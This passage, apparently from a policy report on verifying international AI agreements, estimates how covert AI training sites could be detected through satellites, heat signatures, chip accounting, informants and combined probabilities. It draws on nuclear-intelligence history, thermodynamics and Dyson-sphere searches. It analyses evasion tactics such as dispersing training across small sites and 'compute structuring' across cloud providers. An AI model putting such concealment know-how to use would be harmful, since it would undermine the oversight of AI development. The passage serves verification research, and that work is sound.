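| Heat at full load | 120–140 MW in one place | 2.4–2.8 MW at each |
| Typical cooling | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's |
| Leases and power contracts | 1 | 50 |
| Technicians | 50 | 250 |
| Long-distance links for training | None | 50, in use throughout the run |

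Satellites would easily find the large site if it were in the open. They would probably miss most of the small ones, which are well below the size that can usually be detected and resemble many ordinary buildings. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the world has roughly 1,300 to 30,000 data centers above 1 MW, not counting hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores with similar equipment.

But fifty sites also give informants and investigators fifty opportunities. If each site has an independent probability *q* of exposure during the project, the chance that at least one comes to light is

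1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

If computation is split across 50 small sites, each with an independent chance *q* of exposure, the chance that monitors discover at least one is 39 percent when *q* is 1 percent, 64 percent when it is 2 percent, and 92 percent when it is 5 percent. If a single large site had an 80 percent chance of exposure, dispersal would lower the chance of any discovery only if each small site's risk were below about 3.2 percent. A quiet warehouse with one technician on duty might meet that standard. Meeting it would be harder if the sites shared an electrical contractor or a payroll office, because one careless person could then expose several of them.

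Losing one site does much less damage to a dispersed project. The owner loses 2 percent of the computing, and a training method that tolerates dropouts can continue without it. A monitor that finds a single 2 MW site may also mistake it for a small business. But in the scheme described above, every site holds a full copy of the model, so the owner has to protect fifty copies from theft, and investigators who enter one site may learn which others it has exchanged data with.

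Traffic between sites can reveal a dispersed project in a way that doesn't apply to a single site. In a single building, the heavy traffic between chips stays inside, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the owner can cut the training network off from outside networks. A dispersed project can't isolate its sites this way, and at 0.8 gigabits per second, each site would send more than eight terabytes a day. Encryption hides the data's contents but not its volume or timing, and fifty sites that exchange similar amounts on a common schedule would form a pattern. Streaming DiLoCo makes the pattern less obvious by spreading the traffic out. A rival would also need access to the network, which is unlikely if the owner is a state with its own cables.

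Some owners could hide a training run without building anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes "compute structuring", in which a customer splits a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting limit. The name comes from splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Satellites would have no new building to find, but every company would still have account, payment and usage records, and a regulator that could compare them might see the whole run.

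Low reporting limits also make dispersal harder. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that a duty to register clusters makes evasion much more difficult and easier to detect. One treaty proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Each of the fifty sites would have 125 times that capacity, so inspectors would still have to find a site but could then establish a violation without proving what its chips were doing. The internet scholar Milton Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as the strongest sceptic, thinks that controlling computing in general would require unrealistic control over the world's distributed computers. His objection is stronger against rules that cover ordinary computers than against rules for specialised AI chips, which come from very few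 factories.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (roughly 10 to 100 MW) when an owner actively conceals them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Concealment therefore raises the minimum size that monitors can confidently rule out by up to a factor of ten.

The estimate has little evidence behind it. The paper lists active concealment among the topics it under-investigated and says that the range of what is possible "carries large uncertainty." The image classifier that supports its 10 MW figure for ordinary sites wasn't tested on disguised ones, so the detection rate for those is unknown. Failing to rule out a hidden 100 MW site is also a much weaker finding than showing that someone could build one.

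The supply of chips gives a rough upper limit on how many could be at hidden sites. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records, 15.7 million have a known owner. Much of the other 4.5 million can probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That limit is too loose to reassure a monitor, because a million chips would be enough for about ten projects of 100,000 chips each.

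Even a site at the bottom of the range, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 175 days if it ran at a third of its peak rate of 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size, which is 10^24 operations in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The same site would pass the lowest limit in less than two days and the highest in nearly five years. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass even the highest limit in about 175 days, so a monitor that can rule out only sites above 100 MW couldn't reliably enforce any of the four bans.

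*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so a project that needs 100 MW today would need about 10 MW in five years.

### The claim about Beijing's new military complex

The best-known suspected hidden AI site is a construction project about 30 km southwest of Beijing. The Financial Times reported on it in January 2025, using satellite images and interviews with current and former American officials. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025) relays the report's findings that the site covers at least 1,500 acres (about 6 square kilometres) and that large-scale work began in mid-2024. The images showed deep holes, which military experts believed were for bunkers to protect China's leaders in a war. Guards turned visitors away and signs banned drones and photographs.

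The officials believed China was building a wartime command centre. A former intelligence official told the newspaper that the site's size and "partially buried characteristics" suggested it would replace the Cold War complex in the Western Hills, according to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

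In Next Wave Wire's *Satellite Photos Renew Scrutiny of China’s ‘Military City’* (2026), Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst for the American government, described several "possible underground facilities" joined by possible passageways, and said that a full assessment would need more information. So even the claim that the site has underground facilities is an interpretation of the images, though a reasonable one given the depth of the holes.

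Later images show that the work has continued. Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) compares pictures from January 2023 and May 2026, and in the later ones large concrete buildings have replaced villages and farmland. Pictures from early 2026 show builders adding roofs, with noticeably fewer cranes by April 1. Al Jazeera puts the area at 7.4 square kilometres and, like the Financial Times' sources, describes the site as a command centre. It mentions no large substation or cooling plant, although nobody seems to have been looking for them.

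The AI claim comes from *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, an essay by Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The essay builds on the Financial Times report. It probably dates from August 2025 or soon after, because it mentions a podcast appearance that War on the Rocks' *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025) dates to August 14. Webster argues that the complex has enough space for a huge data center, that its military purpose would explain the guards, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. The essay's picture of excavators at work is AI-generated.

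Webster writes that there is "no public evidence" of large AI computing facilities at the Beijing site and calls his own search preliminary and non-specialist. He adds, correctly, that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence, but finding nothing doesn't support his theory either. His other points show that the site could hold a data center, which is also true of many large construction projects in China. The site's size is less remarkable than he suggests. He compares it with a 92-acre Meta campus, but Stargate Abilene covers 875 acres, more than half the area of the Beijing site.

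Webster also argues that a secret programme would want one huge campus because distance slows training. The newer training methods weaken that argument because they give a secretive government a reason to spread the work across several sites.

His point about the lake can be checked with a rough calculation. A warm lake loses about 30 watts per square metre of surface for each degree above its natural temperature, mostly by evaporation. If a 100 MW site released 130 MW of heat into a lake of one square kilometre, the water would stay about 4 °C warmer. Landsat could compare a lake that size with others nearby. Lakes around Beijing usually freeze in winter, so open water would also show up in ordinary free images. A 10 MW site would warm the same lake by less than half a degree, which a satellite would probably miss.

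## Whether waste heat can be avoided in principle

The owner of a hidden site can move or disguise its heat, but producing less would be better. The physics of computation determines how much less is possible.

### The minimum heat for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit, which means setting it to a known value whatever it held before. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper about computing in the distant future, give the limit as

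E ≥ kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 27 °C this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy, a measure of disorder, can't decrease. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be one of them. Its entropy has fallen, so the surroundings must take up at least as much, normally as heat.

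Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha campus can perform 3.93 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second on 237 MW of IT power:

237 × 10⁶ W / (3.93 × 10²⁰ per second) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation

Each operation releases about 200 million times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erases a hundred, the chips give off two million times as much heat as they must. At the limit, all the computing in Omaha would release about 110 watts, roughly the heat of a person sitting still. Monitors can see large data centers because of how engineers build chips today, and that could change without violating any law of physics.

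Conventional chips can't reach the Landauer limit because they have to be reliable. A memory cell holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and thermal noise flips the bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E_b/kT), where E_b is the height of the barrier. A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. To cut failures to one in 10²⁰, the barrier has to be 66 times as high, and a conventional chip turns about that much energy into heat when it switches. If each operation involves a hundred bits, this still leaves room for a 30,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

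So far, companies have used better chips to compute more, and total heat has kept rising. Epoch AI expects the Omaha campus to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in June 2026 to 904,000 on 395 MW in July 2028. The heat for each H100-equivalent would fall by 63 percent, from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW, while the campus as a whole would give off two-thirds more. (The land for the last two buildings was still empty in May 2026.)

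Computing per watt at Omaha would therefore grow about 1.6-fold a year. The computing capacity of the world's largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continue, the largest site's heat will double every year.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so someone who sees a 0 can't tell which of three pairs of inputs produced it. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because the input can be worked out from the output. In principle, a reversible operation like this needn't release any heat.

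In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. Sandberg and colleagues describe the method:

1. The computer does the calculation and stores every intermediate result.
2. It copies the final answer into blank memory.
3. It retraces its steps in reverse order, which returns everything except the answer to its original state.

If a computer stores its intermediate results and then retraces its steps to clear them, only setting up the input and writing the answer must release heat. But retracing roughly doubles the work, and the stored results take up a lot of memory. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that stored one byte per operation would fill 100 trillion terabytes before the retracing began. More efficient methods exist, but they still need extra steps or memory.

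The calculation also has to be slow. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) explain in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that running a computation at a finite speed causes a kind of friction, which adds entropy to each operation in inverse proportion to the time the operation takes. Halving the speed therefore halves the heat per operation.

Suppose someone built reversible chips that matched the speed and heat of the 100,000 chips at a 100 MW site, and that all their heat came from friction. At a hundredth of full speed, they would do a hundredth as many operations per second, and each operation would release a hundredth of the heat. The site's heat would drop to 10 kW, but a three-month training run would take 25 years. To finish on time, the owner could install a hundred times as many chips, or ten million, which would give off 1 MW in total. That is about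 half the number of AI chips in Epoch AI's records.

Even with unlimited time, the heat can't fall to zero, because errors accumulate and correcting one means erasing a bit. If errors occur at a constant rate, the entropy cost of an operation that takes time t is

a/t + bt

where a measures the friction and b the errors. The cost is lowest, at 2√(ab), when t = √(a/b). A slower computer would waste more on errors than it saved on friction.

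Erasing information can also add entropy to something other than heat. Sandberg and colleagues mention that an ordered reservoir of spins, the magnetic moments of particles, could absorb the disorder instead, but they say preparing one presumably takes physical work unless someone finds one ready-made. None of this helps the owner of a hidden site today, because AI chips now in use constantly erase information.

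### Cooling computers in orbit

Several companies plan to put AI computers in space. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), SpaceX has asked the American regulator for permission to launch a million data-center satellites, and Blue Origin has asked for 51,600. Google could launch its first AI satellites as early as 2027. Space is cold, but it contains no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

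P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area of the radiator, T its absolute temperature, σ the constant from the thermal camera calculations, and ε a number below 1 that measures how well the surface emits heat. To radiate the same power, a cooler radiator has to be larger. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that each megawatt of heat needs about 1,500 square metres at 350 kelvin (77 °C), before allowing for heat from the sun and the Earth. A radiator at 385 kelvin could be about a third smaller, but it would leave less margin for keeping the chips cool.

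A 100 MW data center in orbit would then need

100 MW × 1,500 m²/MW = 150,000 m²

or a square about 390 metres across. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes cooler radiators, at 20 to 30 °C, that give off 370 watts per square metre. These would have to cover 270,000 square metres. The extra area matters less than it seems, because the solar panels are about as large. If they turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, 100 MW takes around 290,000 square metres of them. The proposed design therefore spreads the chips and radiators over the same area as the solar panels.

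An owner could cool the radiator further to evade infrared cameras, but it would soon become impractically large. At 100 kelvin it would need an area of about 22 square kilometres, 150 times as large as at 350 kelvin, and it would still radiate the full 100 MW, only at longer wavelengths.

A monitor could measure the heat of an orbital site more directly than that of a site on the ground. A thermal camera misses nearly all the heat from a site on Earth, but a site in orbit gives off all its heat as radiation, so a monitor could estimate its power from the radiator's size and temperature. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that a chip's peak speed doesn't determine how much it can compute if the satellite can't remove heat continuously. The radiator therefore limits sustained computing, whatever chips are on board. The owner could divide the 100 MW among a thousand satellites,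 each with a radiator smaller than a tennis court, but would have to launch them all in view of other states.

### Searching for the heat of other civilizations

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson applied the same reasoning to entire stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) recounts his idea that a very advanced civilization would want more energy than its planet receives and would surround its star with structures that absorb the light. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere. Whatever the civilization did with the energy, it would have to get rid of waste heat. Telescopes could detect that heat as infrared radiation even if the civilization had no wish to communicate.

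A complete sphere around the sun at the Earth's distance would radiate heat at about 120 °C. A sphere at twice that distance would have four times the area and a temperature of about 5 °C, but would radiate the same total power.

The Ĝ survey looked for civilizations that use the light of a whole galaxy. Its researchers looked beyond the Milky Way because they reasoned that a species able to cross interstellar space would fill its galaxy quickly compared with the galaxy's age, so most galaxies should be either empty or full. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used infrared data from NASA's WISE telescope on about 100,000 galaxies. None turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that they could be converting more than 50 percent, but dust warmed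 by young stars produces the same glow. One of the fifty is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of such dust.

The survey found no galaxy among 100,000 in which a civilization uses more than 85 percent of the starlight, so the share of such galaxies is probably below one in 33,000. It is much weaker evidence about civilizations that use a tenth of their galaxy's light, because natural dust can hide their heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) predicted that a thorough analysis would lower the 85 percent limit to about 25 percent.

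Project Hephaistos searches for partial Dyson spheres around single stars. The two unknowns in its model are the share of starlight the sphere blocks and the temperature at which it re-emits that energy. Suazo and colleagues compared this model with the brightness of about five million nearby stars at visible and infrared wavelengths.

| Stars that remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light years and in all three catalogues | 5,000,000 |
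| Detected at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres | 320,000 |
| Good match to a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Not inside a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or unreliable distance | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

The last step removed 328 stars because another object's light had mixed with theirs. The seven remaining stars, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

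Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, soon found radio sources close to three of the candidates. They suggested that the infrared light came from distant galaxies full of hot dust that lay behind the stars. WISE images blur together objects 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so the telescope would have recorded the star and galaxy as one object.

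The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper pictures, confirmed this explanation for D and E. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere would have been within a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star, too close to appear as a separate object. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star accounts for only about 2 percent of the light from D and 10 percent of the light from E.

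The 2024 team had considered such coincidences but underestimated how many to expect. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy near any given star at about 12 in a million, and applied it only to stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives just a few cases. But a star may be in that group only because a galaxy behind it adds infrared light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues acknowledge that this is too many, since the other checks would have removed some, but it shows why seven coincidences are unsurprising.

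The other candidates look weak too. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, report that G's infrared light comes mainly from a background galaxy. They found significant contamination at B and C, suggestive evidence of it at A and marginal evidence at F. Their method found no obvious problem with D, but the Webb telescope later found a galaxy there. The lack of a clear problem with F is therefore only weak evidence that F is uncontaminated. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars themselves look like ordinary red dwarfs.

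Background galaxies may not be common enough to explain all seven candidates. Ren, Garrett and Siemion assumed a density of about 117 dusty galaxies per square degree. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that 0.5 to 6 would be enough, depending on how close to each star a galaxy has to appear, but the survey they cite counted only 0.032. That survey covered brighter galaxies, and fainter ones could be ten times as common, which would still be slightly below the lowest density needed. The case against the remaining candidates therefore depends more on observations of each star than on this count.

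Astronomers have not confirmed any Dyson spheres, which limits how common very large ones can be. An earlier part of Project Hephaistos found that at most about one in 100,000 stars has a Dyson sphere of the types that are easiest to detect. But the 2024 search looked only for structures that capture at least 10 percent of a star's light. For a star like the sun, that is about two trillion times the power humanity uses, so the search would miss a civilization that used a billion times as much power as we do. It would also miss one whose radiators were much colder than 100 kelvin, or one that sent its energy away in narrow beams. The searches therefore can't show that other civilizations don't exist, or that any that do exist don't compute.

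### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues offer another reason astronomers see no waste heat. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible might save its energy until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, which allows at most E/(kT ln 2) bit erasures with energy E at temperature T, so a joule allows more erasures at a lower temperature. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, this radiation will cool to a final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, when each joule will allow 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. An early civilization would therefore spread out, secure its territory and go quiet.

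The full gain is probably unachievable, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin most errors come from quantum effects that further cooling doesn't reduce. The universe will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, when a joule will be enough for about 300 million times as many erasures as now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization running at this temperature on the matter of a whole supercluster of galaxies would use about 10 gigawatts, roughly half the capacity of the AI data centers in Epoch AI's database.

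For the hypothesis to explain the empty sky, early civilizations would have to exist, expand, coordinate internally and hold their territory. Some would have to choose to wait, and leave few traces while waiting. One impatient civilization could make the explanation fail, unless the sleepers had left machines to restrain it. The paper also suggests a test, since sleepers that cared about preserving matter might prevent galaxies from losing gas and stars, or pull galaxies together into larger groups. Moving galaxies would be very conspicuous, and astronomers have seen no sign of it. This counts against civilizations with such large ambitions, but not against those content with their own galaxy.

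Bennett and colleagues reply that waiting has no benefit at present. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's actual entropy and its maximum possible entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The aestivation argument assumes a store that can supply energy but can't absorb entropy, so all the entropy has to go into the background radiation.

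Real matter can absorb entropy. Take two objects at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder object, and it can continue until both reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max their entropy at the end. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so the civilization loses nothing by starting now.

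Waiting starts to help only once the civilization has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. If that temperature is 3 kelvin, waiting for the background to cool to 0.03 kelvin instead of 0.3 kelvin allows about 14 times as many erasures. A civilization that used each small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would get almost no erasures. Even then, the civilization could first enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as another store.

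The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, since the universe is full of hot stars and cold dust that are far from equilibrium. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that erasure could use up a resource other than energy, but they treated natural stores of such a resource as a minor exception. But both sides simplify their treatment of the expanding universe, and Bennett and colleagues had to build their own model because the original paper didn't specify one. They concede that a more realistic treatment could undermine both arguments.

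If this is right, a powerful civilization has a reason to take control of as much matter as it can, and soon, because stars that shine into empty space waste negentropy. That makes the undisturbed sky harder to explain. But the civilization wouldn't necessarily compute fast. Friction makes faster computation more wasteful, so a civilization with plenty of hardware and limited negentropy would do best to compute at a fixed, possibly very slow, rate. Its waste heat could then be too faint for either search to detect.

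## Estimating how likely a hidden project is to be found

Nobody has a list of past hidden AI projects from which to calculate how often monitors find them. The closest substitute is the record of secret nuclear programmes, which also needed large buildings, special equipment and, in some cases, a lot of electricity. That record shows what kinds of evidence revealed those programmes, but it is too short to give a reliable detection rate, and it leaves out any programme that nobody discovered.

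### What gave secret nuclear programmes away

In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union could make. The enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals, separated the uranium that bombs need by gaseous diffusion, which involves pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Such a plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses.

Some CIA analysts tried to estimate how much power the region generated and subtract what ordinary industry and households used. This works badly unless the secret site is very large. If ordinary use is 4,000 MW and the analysts know it only to within 10 percent, the result can be off by 400 MW, so they could easily miss a 100 MW site.

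Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for Boston's electricity company before he joined the CIA, traced the power lines instead. His colleague Lowenhaupt describes the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*. In July 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room for the Urals grid. A diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations covered one wall, and censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves decoded it piece by piece:

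1. He recognised one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its line connections.
2. Soviet publications reported where that station's lines led, which identified the next panels along.
3. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. Two panels had five and eight dots, and a British delegation had seen five and eight generators at the matching stations.
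4. For lines outside the picture he used published lengths. One line supposedly ran 102 miles from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk", but when he measured 102 miles along the railway he reached Verkh Neyvinsk.

By his own count, he used 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. He also had pictures of the cleared strips under the power lines, taken by camera balloons that had drifted over the Urals. In April 1959 he estimated the power supply to the enrichment plant at 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and his estimate turned out to be about 10 percent too high. Cloud hid the plutonium complex at Kyshtym on the same flight, so the photographs couldn't be used to check his estimate of 150 MW there.

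Reeves measured a physical signature accurately without access to the site. But he didn't have to find the plant. The CIA already knew roughly where it was and what it made, and much of that knowledge came from people. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt describes how the agency followed the German scientists whom the Soviet Union had put to work after the war. He thought the CIA could not have understood its later aerial photographs of the uranium plants without their information.

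Leads also determined where the aircraft flew. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that his prime target for the U-2 flights of August 1957 was a secret city known only as "the Post Box, Tomsk". According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, the Soviet Union built its ten closed nuclear cities in dense forest deep inside the country and left them off its maps.

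Iraq's case shows how an intelligence service can miss a large electrical load. In the 1980s Iraq built electromagnetic separators, which use huge magnets and a lot of power to sort uranium atoms by weight. Foreign governments thought the method obsolete and weren't looking for it. They learned of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when a defector described it and international inspectors photographed the equipment as Iraqi crews drove it away. They hadn't detected the programme from its power supply, since plenty of ordinary industry needs as much.

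Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert inside a building that disguised its shape. Satellites could photograph the building, but it looked like a plain box from above, and the reactor gave off no heat because it had not yet started. The strongest evidence was a set of photographs taken inside the building, which Israel obtained in 2007. Israel bombed the site that September.

Because analysts already know where North Korea's Yongbyon reactor is, they can use satellite images, some of them thermal, to judge whether it is running. They look for steam and for warm water where the cooling system empties into the river.

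Human sources therefore made most of the discoveries in these cases, while physical signatures were better for measuring and checking. The same is probably true of AI, with some differences. A working data center gives off heat, unlike Syria's unfinished reactor, but data centers are also much more common, so finding one is weaker evidence of a hidden project. Power use is also a worse guide to output for data centers than for enrichment plants. A given enrichment process makes about the same amount of product per megawatt-hour every year, whereas the newest planned building at Google's Omaha campus should do ten times as much computing per megawatt as the oldest.

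Monitors of AI have one advantage that Reeves lacked, because only a few factories make advanced AI chips and their customers appear in company records.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting compares the number of AI chips made with the number whose owners or locations are known. The difference limits how many chips a hidden project could have:

chips in hidden sites ≤ chips made − chips accounted for

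Epoch AI's count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, lists known owners for 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips. About 1.12 million of the rest are in China's total, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. If further tracing left about a million chips unaccounted for, a hidden cluster could contain at most that many, and it would be that large only if one owner had collected every missing chip.

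Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but their figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts documented chip smuggling to China at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing that China bought legally or made itself. That implies a lawful total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million in the chip count. The number of physical chips must be different, because one new chip can count as several H100s.

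The world's total AI computing has also grown. The 15.1 gigawatts in Epoch AI's database would power about 15 million H100-equivalents at 1 kW each. If that is 46 percent of the world's AI computing, the total is roughly 33 million, though Epoch AI's range for the share allows a total from 19 to 50 million. An error of 3 percent in 33 million is a million H100-equivalents, as large as the remainder that chip accounting is supposed to measure. Chip accounting from public data can therefore rule out a hidden project with a tenth of the world's computing, but not one with a hundredth.

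#### Owners and locations

Monitors may know who owns a set of chips without knowing where they are. A government could order a company to move 100,000 of its chips to a secret site without changing the list of owners. Inspectors would have to see the chips to confirm their location.

They wouldn't need to see them all. Suppose that every chip has a serial number in a register and that inspectors pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* checks include at least one missing chip is

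1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, 30 checks would reveal the shortage 96 percent of the time. Inspectors would need about 1,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of noticing that 100,000 chips were missing from a world total of 33 million, treating each H100-equivalent as one chip. That is little work for so small a shortage, but the method requires an agreement, an honest register and chips that are hard to counterfeit. Inspectors would also have to investigate chips reported as broken, because an owner could report working chips as scrap. If 1 percent of the world's chips failed and were scrapped each year, 330,000 would disappear legitimately.

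#### What smuggling shows

American export controls test how well supply records work against people who want to evade such records. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Since indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, more than half of the smuggled computing probably left no public trace.

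This is discouraging for a monitor, because the controls carried legal penalties and many journalists were looking. A treaty might do better if both governments enforced it, whereas China had no reason to enforce America's export rules. But a government that cheated on a treaty could also help its smugglers in ways that private traders can't.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated the country's total computing power in two ways. One analyst counted the chips China could have obtained by every route. Another worked backwards from the computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without comparing notes until the end. The analysts trust the figure to within an order of magnitude and would be shocked if it were much more accurate. If the true figure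 were 20 percent higher, the difference would be 560,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five large hidden sites.

The ChinaTalk total includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A count of chips inside China would miss these, and satellite images of a site in Malaysia would show only an ordinary commercial data center. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026, and at a third of the computing suitable for training its most advanced models.

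On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Exporters must also report monthly on some shipments to American-owned buyers in five countries where diversion is a concern. A cluster of 760 H100s draws less than 1 MW, a tenth of the power draw at which satellites reliably find a site, so the new records could cover sites that satellites would miss. ChinaTalk's analysts call the rule a landmark but doubt that the department will enforce it.

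### How separate chances combine

A monitor has several ways to find a hidden project, and each may succeed where another fails. Suppose that satellites have a 50 percent chance of exposing a certain project, informants 30 percent and chip records 20 percent. The project stays hidden only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of discovery is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.72

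or 72 percent. Time has a similar effect. With a 30 percent chance of discovery each year, the chance over three years is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or 66 percent. A monitor with only mediocre methods could therefore do fairly well by using several of them for several years.

These calculations are probably too optimistic, because an owner who is good at defeating one method is likely to be good at defeating the others. Suppose half of all owners are careful and half are careless. The invented chances in this table average to the same 50, 30 and 20 percent as before.

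| Method | Careless owner | Careful owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Informants | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Chip records | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| At least one of the three | 94% | 32% | 63% |

The combined chance of detection falls from 72 to 63 percent. It could fall as low as 50 percent if satellites caught every project that the other two methods caught. The large difference between the two kinds of owner matters more to a monitor than this drop in the average. The careful owner, who presumably also has the most serious project, escapes detection two times out of three.

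Waiting also helps monitors less when some owners are more careful than others. If half of owners are careless and face a 50 percent chance of discovery each year, and the other half are careful and face a 10 percent chance, the average in the first year is still 30 percent. But the chance of discovery over three years is 57 percent, compared with 66 percent if every owner faced a 30 percent chance each year. Over ten years it is 83 percent, compared with 97. Most careless owners are caught by the end of the third year, so a project that is still hidden has an 85 percent chance of belonging to a careful owner, and its chance of discovery in the fourth year is only 16 percent.

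Iraq's separators and Syria's reactor both stayed secret for more than five years. If the chance of detection were a steady 30 percent a year, a project would stay secret for five years only about one time in six. Two cases are too few to establish the rate, especially since people remember these two because they lasted so long, but they are consistent with careful states facing a yearly risk well below 30 percent.

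Detection methods can fail together for ordinary reasons. A state that keeps foreigners out of a region blocks inspectors, informants and survey aircraft at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a site that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. This assumption holds for a large site in a disguised building, but much less well for a small site, where the cooling plant and the electricity bill both look ordinary because the site is small.

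A monitor who finds nothing still learns something. Suppose the monitor initially gives a 10 percent chance that a rival has a hidden project. After a search with a 72 percent chance of success finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.28) / (0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

If the rival is certain to be a careful owner, the same search has a 32 percent chance of success, and finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden project only to 7 percent. How much monitors can learn from a clean result therefore depends heavily on how well the search would have worked against this particular rival, which is what they know least about.

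### The AI Futures Project's estimate

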